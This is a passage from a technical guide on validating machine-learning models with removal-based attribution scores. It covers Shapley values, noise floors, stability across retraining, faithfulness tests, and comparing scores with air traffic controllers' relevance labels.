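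Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a large interaction is important, the smaller ones inside it usually are too. In two tasks, dropping one input from an important interaction left another important one more than 80% of the time. Their method, *ProxySPEX*, uses this regularity to reduce the number of runs about tenfold. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of them to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and then reads the interactions from the trees.

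Across four datasets of text and images, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a method that gives each input a single weight. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier results in which SHAP's scores predicted such outputs worse than always guessing the average. This is weak evidence against Shapley values, because the tests mask inputs at random, which removes about half of them on average. When all subsets count equally, the single scores that fit best are the Banzhaf values. Shapley values give much more weight to subsets that keep nearly all or almost none of the inputs.

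These methods also learn mostly from text with about half the words missing, so an interaction they find may be important in that text but not in the original. It is worth checking each reported interaction by removing only the words involved from the complete input.

The budgets that Butler and colleagues tested would come to between 117 and 469 runs for 15 aircraft, though their inputs had at least 60 parts. Removing aircraft singly and in pairs takes about as many runs as the smallest of these budgets and stays closer to the real scene, so a sparse search is more useful for long documents than for traffic.

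### Objections to Shapley values

Shapley values depend heavily on scenes unlike the one the analyst wants to explain. If 15 aircraft are added to a scene in random order, the number present before a given aircraft is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14. At least half of the other 14 are missing in 8 of these 15 cases, and at most two are missing in only 3. If the model responds strangely to scenes with many aircraft missing, much of the score may reflect that. Banzhaf values rarely use nearly empty scenes, but they don't solve the problem, because less than 1% of their weight falls on scenes with at most two of the other aircraft missing.

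Sparse scenes are a more serious problem for some models than for others. Henderson and colleagues' snapshots cover both quiet and busy periods, so a sparse sector is not unusual in itself. The problem is worse for an image classifier that has never received a mostly black picture. The analyst can also avoid sparse scenes altogether by calculating approximate Shapley values from single and pair removals.

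Shapley values can also give credit to inputs that the model ignores, as happened to the laboratory entry in the hospital example. Critics object to this, but matched draws cause it, rather than the Shapley formula. With deletion, a fixed baseline or overall draws, an input that never affects the output gets a Shapley value of exactly zero. Fumagalli and colleagues found the same effect with a model that used three inputs and ignored a fourth. When all four had a correlation of 0.9 and gaps were filled with matched draws, the ignored input on its own appeared just as influential as the others. Each input's leave-one-out score was small, because the other three made up for its absence.

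The hardest objection to answer is that a Shapley value may not match the effect of any actual removal. Aircraft A has a Shapley value of 2, but removing A lowers the prediction by three clearances if B is present and by one if B is absent. A leave-one-out score, by contrast, is the result of a comparison that anyone can repeat.

The Shapley value is the only score that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, entities with identical effects get equal scores, an entity with no effect gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. These conditions make sense for dividing a payment among partners, but it is less clear that someone validating a model needs to divide anything. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) shows that sharing each joint term equally is only one option, since any shares that add up to one give scores with the correct total. For example,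 assigning both of the extra clearances to A gives scores of 3, 1 and 1. Controllers might prefer this to 2, 2 and 1 if they regard the climbing aircraft as the cause of the conflict. Equal shares are a reasonable default when nobody has grounds for preferring others, but the model's outputs don't establish that A and B are equally responsible.

### Leave-one-out importance under correlation

The two pedestrians are redundant because of how the planner responds to them. Inputs can also be redundant because they carry the same information. In that case, the result of removing one depends on whether the analyst retrains the model.

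Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, analyse LOCO, which retrains the model without one variable. Suppose the outcome is

*Y* = β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + noise,

and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are always equal. Dropping either one loses no information, so both have an importance of zero whatever the values of β₁ and β₂. Someone could wrongly conclude that neither variable has anything to do with the outcome.

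Weaker correlation causes a milder version of the same problem. Du and colleagues show that, with squared error, LOCO measures how much the prediction still varies once all the other variables are known. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the importance of *X*₁ is β₁²(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, this is 19% of what it would be if the variables were independent.

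Two variables can both score zero without being identical. In another of their examples, *X*₁ is the square of *X*₂. Suppose the outcome depends only on *X*₁. Dropping *X*₁ doesn't worsen the predictions, because a retrained model can square *X*₂. Dropping *X*₂ doesn't worsen them either, because the outcome doesn't depend on it.

Du and colleagues don't regard these zeros as errors. A hospital that wants to stop paying for redundant tests should use a score that is zero for them. But the zeros mislead people who want to know which measurements carry the information. For that purpose, Du and colleagues propose converting the variables into independent components, scoring the components, and then passing the importance back to the original variables. Two identical variables then both get the full importance. The results depend on how the analyst does the conversion, and they describe how the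 variables relate to the outcome in a population, not which variables a particular model uses.

Calculating Shapley values by retraining the model on every subset of inputs doesn't always help either. Du and colleagues cite work showing that these values can have the same problem when there are many variables. If a dataset contains a hundred copies of the only useful variable, each copy gets 1% of the credit and may look negligible.

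With a fixed model, the scores depend on how the model combines the duplicates. At the hospital that records a test result twice, half of all patients test positive. Three models could combine the two entries differently and still give identical predictions for every real patient, since the entries always agree. The table shows the models' leave-one-out scores for a patient who tests positive, using overall draws. For the last column, the analyst replaces both entries with those of the same random patient.

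| How the model uses the entries | Ward entry | Laboratory entry | Both removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the ward's | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Averages the two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Alerts if either is positive | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

LOCO would give zero for each entry in all three rows. Removing inputs from the fixed model distinguishes the three, which matters because a fault in the ward's system could turn a positive entry negative. The model that uses only that entry would then miss the patient, while the model that accepts either entry would still give an alert. The last row also shows that a model can use the test even when each entry gets a zero.

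### Which score to use

The right score depends on what the person validating the tool needs to know.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Would the prediction change if the tool failed to detect this entity? | Leave-one-out |
| Does the model use this entity at all? | Leave-one-out, then removal together with possible duplicates if the score is near zero |
| Does the model respond to the conflict between these two aircraft? | Pair interaction |
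| Does the model ignore everything that experts consider irrelevant? | Removal of the whole group |
| How should a display divide the predicted total among the entities? | Shapley value |
| If the tool can process only one entity in detail, which should it be? | Add-one-in |
| Could the next version of the model do without this input? | Retraining without it |

For a scene with about 15 entities, single and pair removals are a sensible starting point. The analyst can use them to find conflicts and pairs of duplicates, estimate the Shapley values, and compare the sum of those estimates with the true total. If the two differ, the next step is to remove larger groups, beginning with the entities that are most alike. Reporting near-duplicates as a group is usually better than ranking them against each other, because their order may change when the developer retrains the model.

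## Checking that the scores are more than noise

Some models give a different output each time they run on the same scenario. For example, a driving model may average 16 randomly drawn paths, and a second run will draw 16 different ones. If an analyst removes a parked car and the average path moves by half a metre, random variation may account for the whole shift. The noise floor is the size of score that this variation produces when nothing is removed. A score below it is no evidence that the entity matters.

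### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the analyst runs the unaltered scenario many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a computer's random draws. The analyst then compares these runs with each other using the formula for scoring removals. If 95% of the resulting scores are below 0.9 m, a removal score of 0.5 m could be noise.

In simple cases the analyst can calculate the floor instead. Suppose the end points of the sampled paths vary along the road with a standard deviation of 1 m. The mean of 16 samples then varies by 1/√16 = 0.25 m from one run to the next. The difference between two such means includes the errors of both, so it varies by

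√(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35 m.

Four times as many samples would halve this.

Each scenario needs its own noise floor. The sampled paths may almost coincide on an empty straight road, but at a junction some stop and others continue, so they spread over many metres. A single floor for the whole dataset would be too high for the road and too low for the junction.

The analyst also has to account for the number of entities. If each of 15 irrelevant entities has an independent 5% chance of exceeding the floor by luck, the chance that at least one does is 54%. Lowering each entity's chance to about 0.3% (5% divided by 15) reduces the overall chance to about 5%.

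Lin and colleagues found that, among scores that treat all entities alike and stay within the range of each entity's actual effects, errors in the subset values can affect leave-one-out the most and the Banzhaf value the least. The Banzhaf value is less sensitive because it averages over every subset, which is rarely practical to compute. But part of the weakness of leave-one-out is easy to fix. Every score subtracts from the same full-scenario output, so an error in that output shifts them all, and it is worth measuring more precisely than the others. With 15 removals and a fixed total number of samples, it is best to use about four times (√15) as many samples for the unaltered scenario as for each removal. With 64 samples for the unaltered scenario and 16 for each removal, the 0.35 m above falls to 0.28 m.

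Henderson and colleagues' air traffic network gives the same prediction every time, so repeated runs would show a noise floor of zero. But small errors in the input still matter. An analyst could shift the aircraft's positions by amounts within the radar's error and record how much the prediction changes. If it typically changes by 0.3 clearances, a removal score of 0.2 is too small to interpret.

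### Why a distance is never zero

A distance can't be negative, so random errors don't average out to zero. If the difference between the two mean end points varies by 0.35 m both along and across the road, a removal that has no effect scores 0.44 m on average, and one in twenty scores more than 0.87 m. In a scene with 15 irrelevant objects, the one ranked most influential would typically score about 0.8 m.

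Averaging the distances from several runs makes them steadier but no less inflated. It is better to average the shifts as vectors, so that opposite errors cancel, and then measure the length of the result. With three independent pairs of runs, this reduces the average score of a removal that has no real effect from 0.44 m to about 0.26 m.

Shared random seeds reduce the noise further. If the runs with and without an entity start from the same seed, the first path in one run uses the same random draws as the first path in the other, and much of the variation cancels. For *K* paths with standard deviation σ, and correlation *r* between the paired paths, the difference between the means varies by

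σ√(2(1 − *r*)/*K*).

With σ = 1 m, 16 paths and a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.11 m instead of 0.35 m.

To estimate the noise, the analyst should repeat the whole comparison with several seeds and see how much each entity's score changes. Comparing the unaltered scenario with itself under one seed can't provide a noise floor, because the difference would be exactly zero. Sharing a seed between the original and altered runs also fails to keep their random numbers matched if the removal changes how many the model draws. For example, if a model draws random numbers for each vehicle, removing one vehicle changes which numbers later draws receive.

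### Erasing objects from driving scenes

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) applied removal attribution to Alpamayo 1, an Nvidia model that predicts a car's path from camera pictures. They chose 210 scenes from the nuScenes collection and, from each scene, took the front-camera picture with the most visible objects. An image generator then erased one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background. This gave 3,062 altered pictures, or about 15 per scene.

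For each picture, the model drew *K* random paths, each a list of *T* future positions. Panda and colleagues averaged the *K* paths into a mean path, *m*(*t*), and compared the mean paths before and after the removal:

average deviation = (1/*T*) Σ |*m*(*t*) altered − *m*(*t*) original|, over all *T* positions

final deviation = |*m*(*T*) altered − *m*(*T*) original|.

They used the mean because comparing only the closest paths could, by chance, make an influential object look unimportant. But the mean can also miss an influential object. If half the paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs through it, and removing the obstacle might not move the mean.

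Panda and colleagues call these measures "seed-stable". They ran the model on all the pictures with three different seeds and ranked the objects in each scene:

| | Ranked by average deviation | Ranked by final deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All objects: kept exact rank | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| All objects: moved two places or fewer | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Top-three objects: kept exact rank | 14.6% | 16.0% |
| Top-three objects: stayed in the top three | 39.7% | 39.5% |

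On average, an object's highest and lowest ranks were 4.7 places apart. If the order were random, the gap for 15 objects would be about 7.5 places. The rankings therefore contain some information, but most objects that reached the top three did not stay there.

This disagreement between runs measures sampling noise, because a new seed changes only the random draws while the model and the pictures stay the same. The noise would appear whether the model relied on one object or on all of them, so it doesn't justify Panda and colleagues' inference that the model rarely relies on a single object. Their explanation may still be partly right. If a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights are redundant reasons to stop, each may score almost zero, and noise will then determine the ranking. Panda and colleagues report neither the number of paths per run nor how far two runs on an unaltered picture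 differ, so readers can't tell how much of a typical score is noise.

The comparison with the real journeys has the same problem. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the one the car actually took in 1,468 of 2,975 cases, or 49.3%. The best path would get closer about half the time even if a removal only triggered a new set of random paths, but Panda and colleagues take the result as further evidence that the model responds to the scene as a whole. Among the objects with the largest deviations, the size of the deviation had almost no correlation (0.03) with the change in accuracy. Helpful and harmful influences could balance this closely, but noise is a simpler explanation.

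Noise could also explain part of the findings from inside the model. About 17% of the removals hardly changed the signal reaching the component that generates the path, yet some of these shifted the path by up to 1.18 m. Panda and colleagues suggest that the removed inputs influence the path through another route. A repeat run on the same picture would have been a useful control, because the internal signal would be identical and any shift in the path would be noise.

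In 70.5% of scenes, the top object's score was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average, which Panda and colleagues present as evidence of disproportionate influence. That threshold suits a single object chosen in advance, but the top object is chosen because its score is the highest. The highest of 15 random, normally distributed scores would exceed the threshold about a quarter of the time. The observed share is much higher, which suggests that some objects have unusual effects, although skewed noise would also raise the share.

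Editing the picture may also introduce error. Objects that ranked first covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those that ranked second. Large vehicles may well matter more, but erasing one also makes the generator repaint more of the picture. A fair control would be to repaint an equally large patch of empty road or sky and measure the deviation. Without this control, even class averages are hard to interpret. Buses had the highest average deviation, 0.66 m, but fire hydrants, of which there were only 17, came second with 0.54 m, ahead of trucks, traffic lights and people.

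Panda and colleagues gave the model a single still image from the front camera and set the inputs from all the other cameras to zero. This confines the test to the front view, but it makes even the "original" input off-distribution for a model designed to use several cameras. The model's predictions may have been less certain than usual, which would raise the noise floor, or may have depended more on the front view. The scores therefore describe the model running on one camera and may not apply to the model that would drive a car using several.

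Some of the effects are probably real. A quarter of the cars scored below 0.054 m, so the noise floor must be low in many scenes, and one car scored 7.8 m. Separating real effects from noise would require measuring the noise floor in each scene.

### Scores after retraining

Retraining a model from a new seed changes its parameters, even with the same design and data, whereas running it with a new seed does not. Jost and colleagues tested both kinds of variation on QEANet, which predicts the path of one vehicle in the nuScenes data. They calculated a Shapley value for every surrounding road user and called a road user helpful if its presence reduced the prediction error.

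When one trained model was run with five seeds, most road users were either helpful every time or harmful every time. Five models trained from different seeds disagreed almost as much as if the labels had been random, in which case all five would agree on only one road user in sixteen. Chance variation in the vehicle's actual path can't explain this disagreement, because all five models were compared against the same path.

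The result is limited because it counts only the signs of the scores. A distant cyclist with a score of almost zero counts as much as the car in front, so the five models might still agree on the few road users that matter most. But it would be unwise to assume this, because for another predictor, MTR, the road users that people had labelled as relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful.

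Jost and colleagues also measured the error with all road users present, with only the helpful ones, and with none. The figures are average distances in metres between the true path and the closest predicted path, and can be compared only within a row.

| Model | All | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
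| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

For QEANet, including only the helpful road users reduces the error by 0.155 m compared with including none, but adding the others cancels about 60% of that gain. Jost and colleagues describe this as a flaw in all the models they studied, although the table shows large differences between models. MTR and EDA, which they tested on another dataset in scenes with at most 24 road users, lose only about 3% of their gain.

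The middle column also makes the models look better than they are, because Jost and colleagues used the true path to identify the helpful road users afterwards. Suppose ten neighbours each raise or lower the error by 0.1 m at random. Their effects cancel on average, but keeping only the five or so that happened to help would reduce the error by about 0.5 m. Developers could not do this in practice because they would not know in advance which neighbours will help.

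Adding a component that limits how much information about other road users reaches the prediction slightly improved the accuracy of QEANet, MTR and EDA, but which road users helped still varied between retrained copies of MTR. Better accuracy does not imply that models from different training runs will use the same inputs.

A removal score therefore applies to only one trained version of a model. If a developer retrains the tool on another summer's traffic, or just from another seed, the old scores are no longer evidence about it, and the analyst has to recalculate them. Henderson and colleagues' tool averages the predictions of five trained versions. Its leave-one-out scores are the averages of the five versions' scores, so they should be steadier than those of any one version. But Henderson and colleagues ran their shuffling test on only the best of the five, so the results may not hold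 for the combined tool.

### Why rankings of correlated inputs change

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, argue that some of this instability is unavoidable. Their result concerns rankings of the inputs to a model by overall importance across a dataset. They define three properties that a ranking might have:

- faithful: whenever a trained model gives one input more importance than another, the ranking puts that input higher;
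- stable: the ranking is the same for every trained version of the model;
- complete: the ranking decides the order of every pair, with no ties.

They assume that for any two correlated inputs, one trained version of the model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose one version of a lender's model relies more on income, and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking has to put one of these inputs first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both versions, so a ranking that does both is unfaithful to one version.

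The proof is sound but short, and the result depends mostly on the assumption. Caraker and colleagues show that this assumption holds if the two inputs are interchangeable in the data, the training procedure treats them alike, and exact ties don't occur. Each order then appears in half of all training runs. They also call the result inescapable for standard methods whenever inputs are correlated, which is too strong, because correlated inputs are rarely interchangeable. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.7, the order never changed once the inputs' true effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9 with the same difference, opposite orders appeared in 48% of comparisons in one experiment and in none in another, so it is unclear how large a difference is enough to keep the order stable.

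Their remedy is to train many models and average the importance scores. Let Δ be the true difference between two inputs' average importance, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one trained model to another. To reduce the chance of getting the order wrong to 5%, the number of models has to be at least

2.71 σ²/Δ².

If σ is twice Δ, this takes 11 models. If the inputs are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough, so the right answer is a tie. Averages over a few models will almost never be exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues treat two inputs as tied if their average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. That threshold is too low for five models, where the usual small-sample threshold is about 2.8.

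The average describes what models trained with a given procedure tend to learn. Like other results from retraining, it can help a developer plan the next version, but a hospital validating the deployed model still needs that model's own scores.

The argument also applies less directly to aircraft than to columns of patient data. A network that processes every aircraft with the same parameters can't learn to favour a particular aircraft, and two aircraft with identical data and surroundings get identical scores in every version. But the network can learn to favour one attribute over another, such as the distance on an edge over the positions that determine it, so versions that use different attributes may score the same aircraft differently.

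### Testing whether scores are faithful

Even repeatable scores can misrepresent what the model uses, for example because the model responds to the gap left by the removed input. Several tests check for faithfulness, but a method can pass all of them and still mislead.

One test is to insert an entity that should not affect the prediction. Makansi and colleagues took a random agent from another scene, or from another time in the same scene, and connected it to the target. Its score should be close to zero. Their comparison favours the real neighbours because it uses the highest of several real neighbours' scores but only one random agent's score, and the highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed a single one. In the driving and pedestrian data, the real neighbours scored no higher despite this advantage, which strengthens that result. In basketball they did score higher, but the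 advantage may exaggerate the gap. A fairer test would insert as many random entities as there are real ones and compare the highest score from each group.

A randomly placed entity can still be relevant. A vehicle directly in front of the target ought to change the prediction, so a high score there would be a good sign. The analyst should instead place the entity where it can't matter, such as behind a barrier or in a distant part of the sector.

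Another test replaces the model's trained parameters with random ones, usually layer by layer, and calculates the scores again. If a heat map looks the same afterwards, it can't be showing what the model learned. Some methods fail because they mostly trace the edges in a picture, which don't depend on the model. Lin and colleagues ran this test on networks for several datasets, including a network that rates wine from its chemical properties. As they randomised the wine network, scores from removal methods diverged from the originals faster than scores from integrated gradients did.

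Removal methods should easily pass this parameter-randomisation test, because they use only the model's outputs, which change when the parameters are randomised. Passing is therefore little evidence that the removal was realistic. A failure would more likely come from a software mistake, such as reusing stored predictions from the original model.

The same reasoning helps when a developer makes a small change to a model, for example to make it run faster. If the new version's predictions never differ from the old one's by more than 0.1 clearances, a leave-one-out score can change by at most 0.2, because it is the difference between two predictions. The developer has to check that the 0.1 limit holds on scenes with aircraft removed as well as on complete ones.

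Deletion and insertion curves test the order of the scores. For a deletion curve, the analyst removes the entities one after another, from highest score to lowest, and plots the output. If the order is good, the output falls quickly. In the invented three-aircraft scene, removing A, then B, then C gives 5, 2, 1 and 0 clearances, while removing C, then A, then B gives 5, 4, 1 and 0. An insertion curve starts from an empty scene and adds the highest-scoring entities first.

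These curves use the same removal method as the scores they are supposed to check. If covering parts of an image with black squares makes a classifier predict "crossword puzzle", the regions where this effect is strongest will get the highest scores. Covering those regions first will also make the curve fall fastest, so the scores will pass the test because of the fault in the removal method. The analyst can reduce this risk by testing with a different kind of removal, for example by scoring aircraft by deleting them and then drawing the curve by moving them to a distant part of the sector.

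Sorting can also give an insertion curve its shape. Adding up any mix of positive and negative numbers, starting with the most negative, gives a total that falls and then rises, even if the numbers are random. Jost and colleagues present a curve of this shape as a key finding. They added road users to QEANet's scenes in order of their Shapley values, with the most helpful first, and the error fell and then rose. Their comparison between datasets is more informative. The error rose much more steeply on new scenes than on the training scenes, which suggests that the model had learned associations with irrelevant road users that held only in its training data.

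## Comparing the scores with expert judgement

A faithful score shows which inputs the model uses, but someone who knows the work has to judge whether the model should use them. *AirTrafficGen* (2025), which describes a system for generating air traffic scenarios, notes that no formal metric determines whether two aircraft are relevant to each other, because this depends on the controller's judgement, the sector and the wider situation. An analyst checking the scores therefore needs controllers to label which aircraft are relevant.

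### Collecting the labels

Operators should label the scenes before they see any scores, since people who see a ranking first tend to find reasons for it. The question they answer also has to match the score. "How much easier would the next ten minutes be without this aircraft?" corresponds to the leave-one-out score for the total. "Which aircraft do you have to take into account when handling B?" corresponds to the change in the prediction for B alone when another aircraft is removed. In the invented three-aircraft scene, where the controller turns B, removing A lowers the prediction for B from three to one, and removing C leaves it at three. An aircraft with a lot of routine work of its own can score high on the first question and zero on the second, so comparing answers to one question with scores for the other would produce disagreements even if neither the answers nor the scores were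 wrong.

de Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, collected labels of the second kind without showing any model's suggestions. Fifteen controllers from the Maastricht centre took part, five from each of three groups of sectors. Each controller assessed 36 static scenarios with one highlighted flight and marked the other flights that made it more complex to handle. The table combines the three groups and counts a flight once for each scenario in which it appears.

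| Controllers who marked the flight | Number of flights |
|---|---|
| None | 1,860 |
| 1 of 5 | 132 |
| 2 of 5 | 59 |
| 3 of 5 | 68 |
| 4 of 5 | 60 |
| All 5 | 89 |

All five agreed on 86% of the flights, which de Rooij and colleagues call a high level of consensus. But most of that agreement concerns flights that were obviously irrelevant. Of the 408 flights that anyone marked, all five marked only 89. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that would arise if controllers marked flights at random at the same overall rate:

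kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.933 − 0.819)/(1 − 0.819) = 0.63.

The observed agreement here is the share of flights that two controllers label identically, averaged over all pairs of controllers. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means it is perfect.

The F1 score ignores the flights that neither side marked:

F1 = 2 × (flights both marked)/(flights one marked + flights the other marked).

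The counts in the table give an F1 of about 0.66 between one controller and another. A model is unlikely to match individual controllers much better than they match each other, so this score is a useful benchmark.

Some of the disagreement arose because controllers used different criteria for marking flights. Some controllers marked every flight that would come too close to another if nobody acted, while others left out conflicts that were easy to solve. Some also marked flights that posed no direct problem but reduced the options for solving one, and some marked any flight they had checked with a distance-prediction tool. In the Brussels West sector, one controller marked 180 flights and another marked 64. Even if the 180 included all 64, the F1 between these two controllers would be only 0.52.

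Clear instructions can settle some of these differences in advance, for example by stating whether an easily solved conflict counts. Rating relevance in degrees helps with the rest, because a controller can put an aircraft that only limits the options in a middle category. Repeating a few scenes is also worthwhile, since de Rooij and colleagues note that controllers don't always rate identical situations consistently.

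The analyst should keep every controller's answers, not only the majority answer. De Rooij and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether most controllers would mark a flight, and its F1 was 0.83 on all flights but 0.90 on those where the controllers were unanimous. Leaving out contested flights makes any model look better, so the analyst should report both figures.

### Two filters tested against controllers

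Kumbhar, Lyu and Borst (2024), in *Determining Flight Complexity and Relevance*, used the Brussels West labels to build a filter that could fade irrelevant flights on a controller's screen. Under the filter's fixed rules, a flight is relevant if its range of levels overlaps with that of the selected flight and the two will pass within 12 nautical miles of each other, either on their present headings within 11 minutes or along their planned routes.

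Its precision, the share of flagged flights that controllers had marked, was 77%. Its recall, the share of marked flights that it flagged, was 90%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.83. However, Kumbhar and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same 36 scenarios on which they measured the result. They describe the scenarios as distinct radar snapshots, but according to de Rooij and colleagues, all the scenarios for a sector used one snapshot, with only the highlighted flight changed. The thresholds may therefore suit one particular arrangement of 26 background flights.

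Henderson, De Ath and Pepper tried the filter on London Middle Sector in 2026 and adapted it with the help of two licensed controllers. Each survey contained 50 static traffic samples of 6 to 23 aircraft, with a median of 15. In each sample, one aircraft was the subject, and the survey highlighted the aircraft that the filter had classed as relevant to it. The controllers could mark a missed aircraft as having "some relevancy" or as "highly relevant", and a wrongly highlighted one as having "some relevancy" or as "not relevant". A single mark of "highly relevant" or "not relevant" was enough to change the label, but "some relevancy" counted only if both controllers chose it.

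After several rounds of changes, the same controllers received 50 new samples for the final test:

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Adapted | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Accuracy, the share of all aircraft labelled correctly, was already 0.90 for the original filter because most aircraft are irrelevant and easy to label.

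The new samples make this a better test than the one in Brussels, but the procedure may have anchored the controllers to the highlights. Correcting a suggestion takes more effort than accepting it, and every mistake that a controller overlooks counts as agreement. The rule for mild corrections has the same effect, because the filter's answer is kept if only one controller has a mild doubt. The paper doesn't specify which filter's highlights the final samples displayed. If they came from the adapted filter, the labels are biased towards it, and the improvement is probably smaller than reported.

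An F1 of 0.84 is also well above the 0.66 agreement between individual controllers at Maastricht. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the sectors differ and merging two controllers' answers removes some disagreement. Still, the filter matches controllers better than they match each other, which is a reason to suspect that the highlights anchored their answers. Henderson, De Ath and Pepper could check this by having other controllers label the same 50 samples without highlights.

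Neither study tests removal scores. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared the workload model's scores with controllers' labels, as Henderson and colleagues proposed. The Maastricht labels, which Delft University of Technology released as *Data underlying the publication Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity* (2025), would be hard to use. They describe each flight relative to the highlighted one, but the workload model needs the whole scene as input and was trained on data from a different sector. The London labels are a better match because their samples come from August 2019, within the period of the model's data. The analyst would remove each of the other aircraft in turn and compare the change in the subject aircraft's predicted clearances with the labels, preferably using only samples from the week that the team kept out of training.

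### Measuring the agreement

Suppose a scene has 15 aircraft and the controllers mark four as relevant. The analyst takes the four aircraft with the highest removal scores and finds that three of them are among the marked ones. If the ranking were random, each of the top four would have a 4 in 15 chance of being relevant, so the expected number of matches is

4 × 4/15 ≈ 1.1.

Three or more matches would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so one such scene is encouraging but not enough, especially if the analyst chose it. Scenes should come from different days, or at least different hours, because consecutive snapshots contain mostly the same aircraft.

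The count of matches doesn't show how badly the model missed the fourth aircraft. The analyst can measure this by pairing each relevant aircraft with each irrelevant one, which gives 4 × 11 = 44 pairs, and counting how often the relevant one has the higher score. If the relevant aircraft rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 9th, this happens in 38 pairs, or 86%. If the last of them ranks 15th, it happens in 32 pairs, or 73%. A random ranking would average 50%. With several controllers, the analyst can also correlate the scores with the number of controllers who marked each aircraft as relevant, so that contested cases don't have to be reduced to a yes or no.

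Beating chance is weak evidence that the removal scores are useful, because a simple rule might do so as well. Suppose that across 50 scenes like this one, the removal scores identify 120 of the 200 relevant aircraft, compared with about 53 by chance. If ranking the aircraft by their own predicted clearances identifies 115, removing them has added very little. For labels that concern one subject aircraft, the obvious rule to compare against is distance from the subject, or the Brussels filter.

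### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Disagreement with experts doesn't show that an attribution method has failed. *UNBOX* (2026), which presents a method for finding the cues an image classifier uses, describes a classifier that recognised baseball players partly by cues common to outdoor sports. A correct account of that classifier should differ from a person's idea of a baseball player, so the paper suggests that low similarity scores may reflect real bias in the model. This may be right, but the same argument could excuse any poor result, so the analyst needs tests that could show the scores are wrong.

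Suppose that aircraft D, a turboprop already at its exit level and clear of all other traffic, gets a removal score of 2 although no controller marked it. If the score is above the noise floor, there are four likely explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of removal | Move D to a distant, empty part of the sector instead of deleting it | The score falls to about zero |
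| Wrong or incomplete label | Ask other controllers about D without showing the score | Several consider D relevant |
| Faulty model | Compare errors with and without such aircraft in changed conditions | Including them makes predictions worse |
| Valid cue that experts don't mention | The same comparison | Including them still makes predictions better |

The analyst should start with the first test, because it takes little effort and needs no controllers. In the second, the analyst should ask about several unmarked aircraft, because asking about D alone would suggest to the controllers that there is something to find. If the new controllers mark D, they should explain why. The first group may have overlooked, for example, that D blocks the only convenient level for another aircraft.

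If neither test explains the score, the model does respond to D, but it may not be right to. For example, if turboprops usually cross the sector at busy times of the summer timetable, the model could have learned to predict more clearances whenever one is present. Controllers wouldn't mention the turboprop because it gives them no work itself.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test sets often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so held-out data from the same summer can't settle the matter. The analyst needs scenes in which the cue and the workload are no longer correlated, such as traffic from a winter timetable.

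*UNMASK* (2026) describes a screening test for text classifiers that searches existing data for such cases, where a cue is present but the correct answer is not the one it suggests. The test compares how often the model gives the suggested answer in these cases with how often it does so when the cue is absent. For air traffic, the analyst could collect 200 scenes with a turboprop and 200 without, all of which turned out to be quiet. If the model predicts a busy period in 60 of the first group (30%) and 20 of the second (10%), the difference is five standard errors, too large to be chance.

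This shows that the model's predictions are associated with the cue, but not that using the cue is a mistake. Even a valid cue can raise the number of false alarms. For example, two aircraft in a real conflict may lead the model to predict a busy period, but a skilled controller may then resolve the conflict with one instruction. That is why the last two rows of the table depend on the average error over many scenes. If including turboprops increases the error on winter traffic, the model learned a regularity of the summer timetable. If including them reduces the error there too, controllers may be able to learn from the cue. A cue that works only in summer might still be acceptable, but then the tool should be approved only for summer use.

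In the opposite mismatch, a controller marks an aircraft whose score is near zero. The model may not be using that aircraft, or the controller may have misread the scene. The other aircraft's positions may also still reflect its presence after the analyst removes it, as with the cars that had stopped for a pedestrian. Or the model may be getting the same information from another input, which the analyst can test by removing both inputs together.

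Some mismatches come from a cue that isn't in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Neither a heat map of a misclassified picture nor removing parts of it could reveal the patch, because the patch wasn't there. The analyst would have to insert the patch and see whether the answer changed to "sheep".

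### How well people use attributions

All of this assumes that the people reading the scores can interpret them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists who used two common tools, including the software for SHAP. They watched and questioned 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Controllers and doctors usually have less statistical training, although a score measured in clearances is easier to explain than a SHAP chart.

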